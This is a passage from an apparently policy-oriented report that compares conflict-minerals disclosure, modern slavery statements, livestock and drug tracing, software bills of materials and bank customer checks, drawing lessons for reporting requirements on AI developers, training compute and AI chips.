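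Later reports were not much better. The table combines GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) with GAO's figures for 2020 and its final review. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year of filing | Companies filing | Investigated further | Of these, could not determine origin | Approximate share of all filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 79% | 67% | 53% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 78% | 44% | 34% |
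| 2023 | 1,017 | 94% | 62% | 58% |

GAO estimated the percentages from samples, with a margin of error of up to 10 points in 2023, so small changes mean little. But the results clearly did not improve steadily over the eight years. The share of companies reaching a preliminary conclusion did rise from 49 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2023, mainly because more of them said their metal "may have" come from the region.

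Only 15 percent of the companies that investigated further in 2023 could tell whether their metal had financed armed groups, and all of those that could said it hadn't. The law lets companies answer "unable to determine," so one that suspects its metal did finance armed groups has little reason to find out. The EU's "N/A" option for energy use similarly lets AI developers avoid answering.

Questionnaires also fail for practical reasons. One company may have about 1,000 suppliers, and some components pass back and forth between the same factories several times. GAO found that 42 percent of the companies that surveyed suppliers in 2023 reported that some had not replied. Even a high response rate may not be enough. Suppose 90 percent of firms at each stage answer correctly, and a question has to pass through five stages. The chance of a correct answer from one chain is

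0.9^5 ≈ 59 percent.

If a product's tin arrives through ten such chains, the chance that all ten answers are correct is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A developer that asks a data vendor about its subcontractors' subcontractors would face the same problem.

### What did compliance cost?

Two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee told Donald Trump in June 2026 that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on the rule, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). If the dollar figure refers to the first year, it averages about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed. Spread over all reports filed from 2014 to 2023, it averages about $63,000 per report.

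The true total is probably higher. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), an opinion piece, puts it in the billions. That fits the SEC's 2012 forecast of $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. Large manufacturers can afford this, but the cost is high for reports that mostly don't answer the main question.

### The ruling on compelled speech

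The original rule made companies describe some products as not having been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The judges thought the label went beyond stating a fact because it made a company accept moral responsibility for a war. They upheld most of the rule, including the duty of companies to ask where their minerals came from.

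The ruling still weakened the reports considerably. SEC staff responded that companies could leave out the labels and needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the due diligence report. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit.

That relief still applies, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Companies must still make a good-faith inquiry into origin and publish a short account of it. The SEC's commissioners could enforce the full rule, because staff guidance doesn't bind them. But GAO heard from industry that some companies expect no penalties and may choose not to comply. The letter to Trump asks him to end, revise or waive what remains.

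An AI law that requires disclosure of a date, a supplier's name or a number of chip-hours resembles the part of the rule that the court upheld, but one that made developers describe a model as "not found to be safe" would resemble the part it struck down. The ruling doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, which is considering xAI's challenge to California's training data law.

### Did the law reduce violence?

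Researchers have mostly compared places within eastern Congo. They measure how much violence changed after the law in the mining areas it affected most, and subtract the change elsewhere:

effect = (after − before, affected areas) − (after − before, other areas).

This works only if violence would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups.

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, used data from 2004 to 2012 and found that the law increased looting and moved battles towards gold mines. They explain this with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to stay at a mine has a reason to protect the miners so that it can keep taxing them. When foreign buyers abandoned the region's tin, tantalum and tungsten, armed groups lost that income and could replace it by robbing civilians or by fighting over gold, which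 is easier to smuggle.

In a 2018 study, Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis to 2015 and included more mines. They summarise the study in the Cato Institute's *More Legislation, More Violence*. In territories with an average number of gold mines, the frequency of battles rose by 44 percent, of looting by 51 percent and of violence against civilians by 28 percent.

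Local people also lost income. GAO cites a study by Jeffrey Bloem that found the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42 to 51 percent. Parker and two other colleagues estimated in 2016 that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, perhaps because families could afford less food and health care.

A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues is more favourable. It found that after companies began reporting in 2014, violence fell around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, although it rose around gold mines. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, dispute the fall. They object that Baik's data begin in 2010, when buyers were already reacting to the law, so the study compares two periods after the law had taken effect. Using data from 2004 to 2022, they found no measurable effect around tin,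 tantalum or tungsten mines, but a 69 percent higher chance of violence in affected territories with an average number of gold mines.

Rockmore and colleagues also point out that a new monitoring project greatly increased the number of recorded attacks after 2017. Better recording could make violence appear to rise, but it is unlikely to explain a decrease. Their result for gold mines held when they removed the project's reports. GAO reached similar conclusions, but it used much the same data and method, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings. GAO also found less violence in affected territories with the fewest and the most tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, which gives Baik some support.

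The disagreement over dates affects how much harm can be blamed on disclosure. Congo's government banned small-scale mining in the affected provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and electronics companies stopped buying untraceable metal in 2011. Both happened years before companies published their first reports, so much of the early harm came from the ban and the boycott rather than the reports. But the law prompted companies to leave the region, because avoiding it was easier than checking each mine. A developer that had to report on Kenyan data workers might similarly move the work to another country instead of asking for them to be paid more.

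### Why auditors turned to smelters

Smelters and refiners turn ore into metal, and there are few of them compared with the mines that produce the ore and the factories that use the metal. GAO calls them a "choke point". Apple had 242 smelters and refineries in its supply chain (Kim and Davis, 2017, *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals*), while eastern Congo alone has thousands of mines. Smelting also mixes ore from different places, so a factory can't tell where the ore came from by examining the metal.

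The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry group, runs the main audit programme. It sends independent assessors to check how smelters choose and examine their sources, and publishes a list of the smelters that pass. A phone maker then only needs to find out which smelters its suppliers use and look them up. In 2023, 79 percent of filing companies used this kind of audit data, and one reported dropping every smelter that didn't meet the programme's standards.

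Smelters can refuse to take part in the audit programmes, and some have left, arguing that the SEC rule doesn't cover many of their direct customers. Smelters also treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret, so a programme may tell customers only that a source is "high-risk" or give them one combined list of countries for all its smelters.

The audits also depend on the records that come with the ore. In April 2024, M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, seized the coltan mines around the Congolese town of Rubaya, which supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) draws on interviews with smugglers to allege that at least five of Rwanda's seven largest coltan exporters bought ore from these mines. The smugglers said false tags made the ore look Rwandan. All eight smelters that process Rwandan coltan had passed their audits,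 according to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon responds to allegations linking the company to conflict coltan* (2026).

Global Witness says the metal "may have" reached Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, which is a much weaker claim than tracing it to a particular product. Amazon replied that it was committed to respecting human rights in its supply chain. One tagging scheme denies that it tagged conflict coltan, and the other says its controls work.

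A physical test can reveal false paperwork that an auditor would accept. Global Witness saw laboratory results for a sample with more than 41 percent tantalum, well above the usual grade of Rwandan ore. A smelter could make the same comparison on every delivery, and an auditor could ask to see the results.

### Are chipmakers in the same position?

AI chips have an even narrower choke point, since one company has about 86 percent of the market. They are also easier to trace than metal, because each chip keeps its serial number.

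But a smelter can test the ore it receives before paying, whereas Nvidia has to judge a buyer before the chips leave and can be diverted. After that, it depends on the buyer's cooperation, as it did at Megaspeed. Smelter audits are therefore a better model for inspecting data centres than chipmakers, because an inspector at a data centre can compare the machines on site with the sales records.

Both cases show that information is easier to collect when there are few firms to ask, but it may still be wrong. Nvidia reported no evidence of diversion from its early site visits, and auditors reported no evidence that the smelters had conflict links, but others later alleged both. A regulator that relies on a few firms for information also needs a record from outside them, such as a customer's delivery papers or a laboratory result.

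### Britain's modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires much less than the American rule. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. A company may lawfully state that it has done nothing, and there is no fine for failing to publish. The government can ask a court to order publication but apparently never has.

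An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying. In 2022 researchers at Lancaster University, working with Britain's accounting regulator and its anti-slavery commissioner, examined 100 large listed companies. About one in ten had no statement, and the researchers found only about a third of the statements clear and easy to read.

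A well-written statement can also leave out abuses at nearby suppliers. The fashion retailer Boohoo published statements while some of its suppliers in Leicester underpaid their workers. After press reports in 2020, Boohoo commissioned a lawyer's review, which found the allegations substantially true. It later published a list of its British manufacturers, which is more useful than a paragraph about the company's values because journalists and unions can visit the addresses. Most AI developers' descriptions of the people who label their data are as hard to check as a paragraph about values, since EU rules don't require developers to name the labelling firms.

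### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to act as well as report. They must look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains, and try to prevent or end what they find. National authorities can investigate and fine them.

The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026, before any company had to comply.

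| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| First duties | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rules | National law |

Companies also no longer have to map their whole supply chain in detail. They can start from information that is reasonably available and focus on the areas where harm is most likely. They should question partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they can't reasonably get the information another way.

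This should prevent some of the pointless questionnaires that the American rule produced. But companies may keep looking where others have already found problems and miss subcontractors nobody has heard of. ASML is large enough to be covered, but most data vendors are not. A developer with enough turnover in the EU might still have to examine a vendor's working conditions. It is too early to say whether the directive will work.

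Since January 2021, a more focused EU rule has required importers of the four metals to check their sources. These importers are closer to the smelters than phone makers are, so they have fewer stages to ask about. But the rule doesn't cover metal that arrives inside finished electronics.

### A public report that changed behaviour

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, section 1503, requires mining companies to include safety violations at their US mines in their financial reports. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these mines with others whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. The mines also became slightly less productive, which suggests that managers had made real changes.

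Government inspectors had already published these violations online, but the law put them in front of investors, who could press managers to improve. Omissions were easy to catch because anyone could compare a company's report with the inspectors' records. The mine regulator could also fine companies for the violations themselves. The companies also controlled their own mines, so they could fix problems without persuading a distant supplier. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

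A developer's report of its training compute could have several of the same advantages. The developer controls how much compute it uses, a regulator could compare the reported total with a cloud provider's bill, and a false figure could lead to a fine. Few companies rent out enough chips to train a frontier model, so the regulator would know whom to ask. A report on the origin of training data has fewer of these advantages because data suppliers are numerous and no inspector keeps a separate record.

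## Have tracing records for goods and software worked?

The conflict minerals rule requires companies that have already bought a product to ask where it came from. Other industries give each item an identifier and require every firm that handles it to keep or pass on a record. European farmers have done this with individual cattle since the 1990s.

### Cattle after mad cow disease

In March 1996 the British government announced that people might be able to catch mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE) from cattle. Many consumers lost confidence in beef, and the EU banned British exports. The next year the EU made every member state trace cattle individually. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011) describes the system's four parts: two numbered ear tags, a passport listing the animal's movements, a register on each farm, and a national database.

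The National Audit Office's *Identifying and Tracking Livestock in England* (2003) put the cost of tracing England's cattle, sheep and pigs at about £55 million a year, or just over £2 an animal. The government paid slightly more than half. By comparison, the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease cost Britain over £8 billion. If an outbreak like that happened once every 30 years, tracing would roughly pay for itself by cutting the damage by a fifth:

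0.2 × £8 billion ÷ 30 ≈ £53 million a year.

It is unclear whether tracing achieves this. The National Audit Office's *Resilience to animal diseases* (2025) found that the government still struggled to put a value on the benefits of its livestock information programme.

Most of the fall in British BSE cases probably came from a ban on feeding cattle the remains of other cattle and sheep, though the European Commission counts the control of the disease as a success for tracing. The ban came before cattle passports, which first appeared in 1996. Cases had already fallen from nearly 37,000 in 1992 to about 8,000 by then, and they fell to around 1,000 in 2002.

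Tracing is more clearly useful for finding the few animals that a new case puts at risk. When officials confirmed BSE in a Scottish cow in May 2024, they identified two of her recent calves and 45 cattle from her cohort, according to the Welsh Government (2026). They culled and tested 43 of the cohort and one calf, all with negative results. The other calf had already gone for human consumption.

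Foot-and-mouth disease is a harder test because it spreads within days. Farmers had three days to report a movement, and about a fifth of reports were late. During the 2001 outbreak the database helped officials plan the disposal of carcasses, but they made little use of it to trace movements. One in eight cattle had an incomplete history, partly because a farmer who bought an animal had to report its arrival but not where it came from. Automatic checks helped reduce errors in applications for cattle passports. A quarter of postal applications had a mistake or a gap, compared with 1 percent of those made on a website that checked entries immediately.

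The records were more useful in the 2007 outbreak, which began in Surrey. Volkova, Bessell and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of risks of foot-and-mouth disease in Scotland*, searched them for animals that might have carried the virus north. They found 111 cattle on seven Scottish farms at the end of possible chains of contact, but the animals' individual identification numbers showed that none had come from the risk zone.

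Farmers recorded sheep only in batches. Six sheep had left the zone for a Welsh showground, and five days later sheep from that showground went to five Scottish farms. Nobody could tell whether the six were among them. Vets inspected all 12 farms and found no disease, but they discovered three movements missing from the records. A chip with its own serial number is like the cattle, while a dataset that a vendor has mixed from several sources is more like the sheep.

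Tracing also worked poorly across borders. About three million cattle a year moved between EU countries or into or out of the EU, but the national databases used different formats and did not exchange data. The European Parliament's *Beef* (2004), which summarises an EU audit, reports that every attempt to reconcile the databases had failed.

The United States has much weaker cattle tracing. *Assessment of cattle traceability using electronic identification and digital movement reporting* estimates that only about 3 percent of cattle movements there are digitally traceable. Smith and Sanderson (2026), in *Animal disease traceability*, simulated foot-and-mouth outbreaks under current tracing and under electronic tags. Current tracing finds about 85 percent of contacts and can take more than a week, while the tags find 99 percent within a day. The tags reduced outbreak size most when officials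 detected the disease late, on day 21. This is a model's prediction, but it fits the British experience that records are of little use if they can't be searched before the disease spreads.

### Serial numbers on medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 covers most prescription medicines. Each package carries a barcode with a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, according to Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies pass this data along electronically with the package. The government doesn't run a central database, so an investigator has to ask each firm for its part of the package's history.

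Congress gave the industry ten years to prepare. The last requirements took effect in November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then allowed a one-year "stabilization period" and gave manufacturers, wholesalers and large pharmacies further extensions. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians are exempt from some requirements until November 2027, 14 years after the law passed. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that smaller pharmacies still struggle to find the resources to trace individual packages.

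Nobody appears to have measured whether the law has reduced the number of counterfeit medicines reaching patients. In 2022, the drugmaker Gilead alleged that distributors had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines, with forged papers tracing them back to Gilead. A pharmacy could expose such a forgery by checking a bottle's serial number with Gilead. But some of the bottles were genuine ones that dealers had resealed, in some cases with the wrong pills inside, and their serial numbers would have been genuine too. The American law doesn't require pharmacies to cancel a package's serial number when they dispense it. EU pharmacies have had to do so since 2019, which makes a used box harder to resell.

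### Lot codes on food

A 2011 law required the FDA to improve the tracing of high-risk foods, and the agency finished its rule in 2022. The rule covers foods such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and some fish. The firm that first packs the food gives each lot a code, and later firms record the code when they ship or receive the lot. Each firm must be able to send its records to the FDA within 24 hours. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $570 million a year and bring $780 million in health benefits, though both figures were very uncertain.

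Firms were supposed to comply by January 2026. The FDA proposed a delay of 30 months after companies said they needed more time to coordinate their systems, and Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, so there are no results yet from the rule itself. The best-known measurement comes from a trial by the supermarket chain Walmart, whose staff took almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm. With a complete, shared digital record, it took 2.2 seconds. The trial didn't measure how hard it is to get thousands of farms and packers to complete such a record.

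### The Log4j flaw

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and those components contain others. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of events. In December 2021 its volunteer developers disclosed a serious flaw. If an attacker could get a program to log a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into a login form, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it.

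The developers quickly released a corrected version, but companies had to find which of their programs contained the old one. Google's researchers initially counted more than 35,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java components, about 8 percent of the total. In over 80 percent of those packages, Log4j was inside another component, often several levels down. A US government review board later reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year's work for 18 people.

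A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of a program's components. A hospital with an SBOM for each of its programs could have searched the lists for Log4j instead of writing to every supplier. It would still have had to ask whether each program containing Log4j used it in a way that attackers could exploit, and then wait for a corrected version.

### US rules and their loosening

The US government had begun asking for these lists before Log4j. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates that a software company sent to its customers, including federal agencies. Joe Biden responded with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. Two months later the Commerce Department published the minimum contents of an SBOM: the supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, the links between components, and who wrote the list and when.

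An SBOM would not have revealed the malicious code in SolarWinds' software, because the company didn't know it was there. A data vendor's list of sources would also miss text that somebody had secretly planted in one of them.

From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to have software producers sign a statement that they followed secure practices. Agencies could also choose to demand a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Trump administration withdrew this policy in January 2026, calling it unproven and burdensome, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

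Medical devices are an exception. A law passed in December 2022 requires companies to provide an SBOM when they ask the FDA to approve a device with software that can connect to the internet. The FDA can refuse to consider an application without one, which gives manufacturers a much stronger reason to write an SBOM than a request from a single hospital would.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of these products must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. They must keep it in their technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to show it to customers. A breach of the Act's main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

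The main weakness is that the list has to cover only "top-level" components, meaning those the manufacturer's program uses directly. If finished products resemble the packages Google examined, a list that met only this minimum would miss Log4j in more than 80 percent of cases. An official could look up each component's own SBOM, but volunteers who publish free components outside a business don't have to write one.

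Other parts of the Act may partly make up for this. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Officials can collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to find components that many of them depend on, so they could discover a shared weakness that no single manufacturer could see.

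The Act will cover some AI products, such as a device or downloadable program that contains a model, but a chatbot that people use only through a website is mostly outside its scope. The Act defines an SBOM as a record of software components, so manufacturers probably won't have to list training data.

### How complete are the lists, and who uses them?

The security company Chainguard examined about 3,000 public software bills of materials (SBOMs) in 2023 and found that only about 1 percent contained all of the US government's minimum entries. If an SBOM names a component but omits its version, users can't tell from it whether the component has a known flaw.

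Companies usually generate the lists with software, and different tools produce different lists. In a 2024 study, Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects and found large differences in the components the tools reported. Eric O'Donoghue and colleagues used two tools to make SBOMs for 2,313 packaged programs, then searched the SBOMs for known flaws. The number of flaws they found varied greatly depending on which tool they had used to make the SBOM.

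Companies seem to use the lists even less often than they produce them. Boming Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 software practitioners and surveyed 65 for a 2023 study. They found that most third-party components came without an SBOM and that good tools for reading the lists were scarce. That was before the EU rules, so practice may have improved. No study seems to have shown that companies with SBOMs suffer fewer breaches, and a company that knows about a flaw may still not fix it. Three years after the Log4j disclosure, about 13 percent of the component's downloads were still vulnerable versions, according to the software company Sonatype.

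### What would an AI bill of materials contain?

An AI bill of materials would extend the list to models and datasets. The two main SBOM formats already allow this. CycloneDX added entries for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. The entries are optional, so a developer can produce a valid file that contains very little information.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that summarises patients' notes. An AI bill of materials could show that the program uses version 2.1 of a particular model, that the model's developer adapted it from an open model, and that the adaptation used three named datasets. If researchers later found planted text in one dataset, the hospital would know to ask about it. If Mercor had given its customers a component list, they could have seen that the company used LiteLLM, the software package through which attackers reached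 Mercor.

| Fact | Does it fit? | What can the next firm check? |
|---|---|---|
| Software components | Yes | The files, if it receives them |
| Model version | Yes | The model's digital fingerprint, if it can download the model |
| Dataset name, version and licence | Mostly | That the file matches its fingerprint, but not that the authors agreed |
| Chip serial number | Yes, in a record of movements | The chip's electronic identity |
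| Compute used to train a model | Only as the developer's statement | Very little |
| Compute a customer is using | No | Nothing, as only the provider and customer have the figure |
| Customer's purpose | No | Nothing |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. It therefore works well for identifying an exact copy of a model or dataset. It works less well after a developer removes duplicates or filters out some of the text, because the new file has a new fingerprint. The developer would need to record the old fingerprint and the changes made to the file. Fingerprinting LAION-5B has another problem, because the dataset is a list of links and two developers could download different images from the same version of the list.

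A customer that uses a model over the internet can't calculate the model's fingerprint, so it has to trust the developer's version number. The developer would need to give each update a new number, including changes to the standing instructions that affect the model's answers.

An SBOM lists a product's ingredients and is the same for every copy, so the list for a server could name its type of chip but not identify the individual chip. Finding a diverted chip requires a record more like a cattle passport, which follows one animal. The record would need the chip's serial number and each successive owner. Location checks could then test whether the last entry is still right.

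The compute used to train a model is a fixed number that a developer could enter in the list, and SPDX already has a field for training energy. But the buyer can't measure either figure from the finished model. A customer's current compute use changes every hour, and the purpose of that use can change without a new delivery. Bills, customer checks and inspections are better sources for these facts.

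The main objection to these records is likely to be that they would reveal trade secrets. The US Army considered demanding AI bills of materials from its suppliers, but after companies worried about revealing their intellectual property, officials said in 2024 that they would ask for a shorter summary instead. A developer could give the full list only to a regulator, but the regulator would then have to warn customers when a fault appeared.

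Automation could make the lists cheaper to compile, though not necessarily more accurate. A program can copy a dataset's licence from the website that hosts it, but these sites often omit the licence or list the wrong one. The people who collect the data can best record its origin. Farmers, similarly, have to tag a calf before selling it.

### Common identifiers and buyers that refuse

Tracing records are most useful when different firms use the same name for the same thing. British officials could search for a cow across thousands of farms because every farm used its ear tag number, but EU officials had trouble tracing cattle across borders because the national databases didn't match. Similarly, the US government's database of software flaws uses one naming system while many SBOM tools use another, so a search can miss a flawed component even when the SBOM lists it. AI developers would need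 to agree on identifiers for models and datasets before a regulator could search many companies' lists at once.

Farmers also had a strong reason to keep the records. British markets and slaughterhouses could accept only cattle with official tags and matching passports, and farmers without proper paperwork could lose subsidies. The National Audit Office found high compliance for this reason, although many records still contained mistakes. US drug law likewise forbids pharmacies to accept medicines without the required transaction data, though the exemptions have weakened this rule for small pharmacies. By contrast, federal agencies never had to refuse software that came without an SBOM.

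Governments could refuse AI products that lack a component list, and cloud companies could refuse to offer customers models without one. Developers could refuse undocumented datasets, but a developer under pressure to release a model might accept poor documentation if its competitors did.

Refusal is less likely to stop chip smuggling, because a smuggler's customer wants the chips with or without papers. The pressure would have to come from firms the customer still needs, such as Nvidia and the server makers, which could refuse repairs and software support for any chip whose current owner didn't match the record. This would make smuggled chips less valuable, but a buyer could still use unofficial repair shops and copied software.

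## Have customer checks and sales reports by suppliers worked elsewhere?

Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute are modeled on the rules for banks, which have checked customers and reported on them for decades. US drug distributors have similar duties, and many companies that make DNA to order check their customers voluntarily.

### How a bank checks a customer

When a furniture importer opens an account at an American bank, the bank collects and verifies the company's name, address and tax number. It then asks who the beneficial owners are and verifies their identities too.

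After that, software monitors the account. If the importer usually receives $50,000 a month and suddenly deposits $2 million in cash, the software raises an alert. An employee investigates and often finds an innocent explanation. If the employee finds none, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) explains that this duty generally starts at $5,000. It applies if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, the customer is evading the rules, or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose.

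The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. It must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not.

In November 2026, FinCEN proposed to make permanent an exemption that lets banks skip verifying a company's owners again when it opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The rule covers 14,554 financial institutions, which open about 5.5 million company accounts a year, according to Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026).

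### What do the reports achieve?

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 financial year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The usefulness of these reports is hard to judge because each measure of it is incomplete. The table combines FinCEN's figures with three other sources: the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry survey of 19 large banks; regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises a GAO audit; and Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a review.

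| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigations by the US tax agency that began with a report, 2025 | 11.7% | Other agencies' cases |
| The same agency's new investigations whose main subject appeared in a report, 2025 | 88.6% | Whether the report helped |
| Suspicious activity reports that led investigators to contact the bank, 2017 | 4% at the median bank | Reports they used without contacting the bank |
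| Cash reports that investigators opened in FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | 5.4% | Searches in agencies' own systems |
| Criminal money seized, by UN and Europol estimates | 0.2% and 1.1% | Crime that the checks deterred |

Critics emphasise the gap between the first two rows. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) argues that if the reports mostly help investigators who already suspect somebody, those investigators could get the same records with a warrant. Anthony estimates that 275 of the tax agency's investigations began with a suspicious activity report. Counting every type of report raises the estimate to about 308, and other agencies' cases would add more, but the total would still be tiny compared with 28.7 million reports.

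The weakness in this argument is that an investigator with a warrant has to know which bank to ask. FinCEN can find out by sending a suspect's name to thousands of institutions at once. In 2025 it sent 6,883 names and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each name. A regulator looking for a developer that had split a training run among several cloud providers could use the same method.

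In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used the reports in investigations. Responses to FinCEN's own surveys were even more favorable, but only 2 to 10 percent of the people asked between 2018 and 2022 replied.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Anthony cites $59 billion a year. GAO examined 11 banks and found that compliance made up about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 percent at the three largest.

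Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), makes the harshest comparison. Pol estimates that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol admits in the abstract that the data are poorly validated. Judge and Kashyap also note that seizures are a misleading measure, because a system that deterred most crime would have little left to seize. They conclude that the checks are clearly better than nothing but fall far short of what they could achieve.

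### Defensive reports and closed accounts

Regulators fine banks for missing reports but rarely for unnecessary ones, so cautious banks file when in doubt. Suspicious activity reports rose from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the increase is defensive filing, since fraud has grown and software has improved. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 paper that very large fines can reduce what the authorities learn, because banks respond by reporting almost everything. He suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

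The 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up, investigators contacted a bank about roughly one alert in 600. Each report took an average of 21.41 hours by the industry's estimate and 1.98 hours by FinCEN's, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At those rates, 4.8 million reports would take about 51,000 full-time staff by the industry's estimate, or 4,800 by FinCEN's. The higher figure is probably too high for the whole industry, because it comes from a survey by the banks' own lobby.

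Banks could improve their reports if they knew which ones had helped. But according to MeriTalk, law enforcement agencies usually don't record this, so FinCEN can't tell the banks.

Outdated thresholds add to the volume of reports. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have removed at least 90 percent of the reports filed each year since 2014. As compute thresholds age, by contrast, they catch fewer capable models.

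Banks also save money by refusing customers who are expensive to monitor, such as money-transfer companies and charities that work in war zones. In 2018 GAO found that most banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Banks have to keep any report secret, so a customer may never learn the reason and be unable to correct a mistake. A small AI company with foreign investors could lose its computing power in the same way.

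### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had an anti-money-laundering programme that looked adequate on paper, but it chose not to monitor many types of transaction automatically, including most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, went through without automatic monitoring (IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024)).

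Executives had ordered the budget kept flat from year to year, although profits and risks were growing. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing its large cash deposits.

TD Bank's regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, yet the monitoring remained largely unchanged from 2014 to 2022. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. Its fines across all agencies came to about $3 billion, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*. It also had to accept an outside monitor and a $434 billion cap on the assets of its US banks, Axios reports in *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The cap may hurt more than the fines because it stops the business from growing. A regulator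 could similarly bar a cloud provider from adding chips until it fixed its customer checks.

The laundered money was less than 0.004 percent of the unmonitored total, so inspectors who sampled transactions at random would almost certainly have missed it. They could have found the gap in monitoring much more easily by asking what share of transactions the software covered. Similarly, an inspector could ask a cloud provider what share of its chip-hours went to customers whose owners it had verified.

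### The ownership register that the US abandoned

A bank that asks who owns a company needs a way to check the answer. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to help by making most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which expected about 32 million to do so. Leddy notes in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters said the information would help expose the abuse of shell companies.

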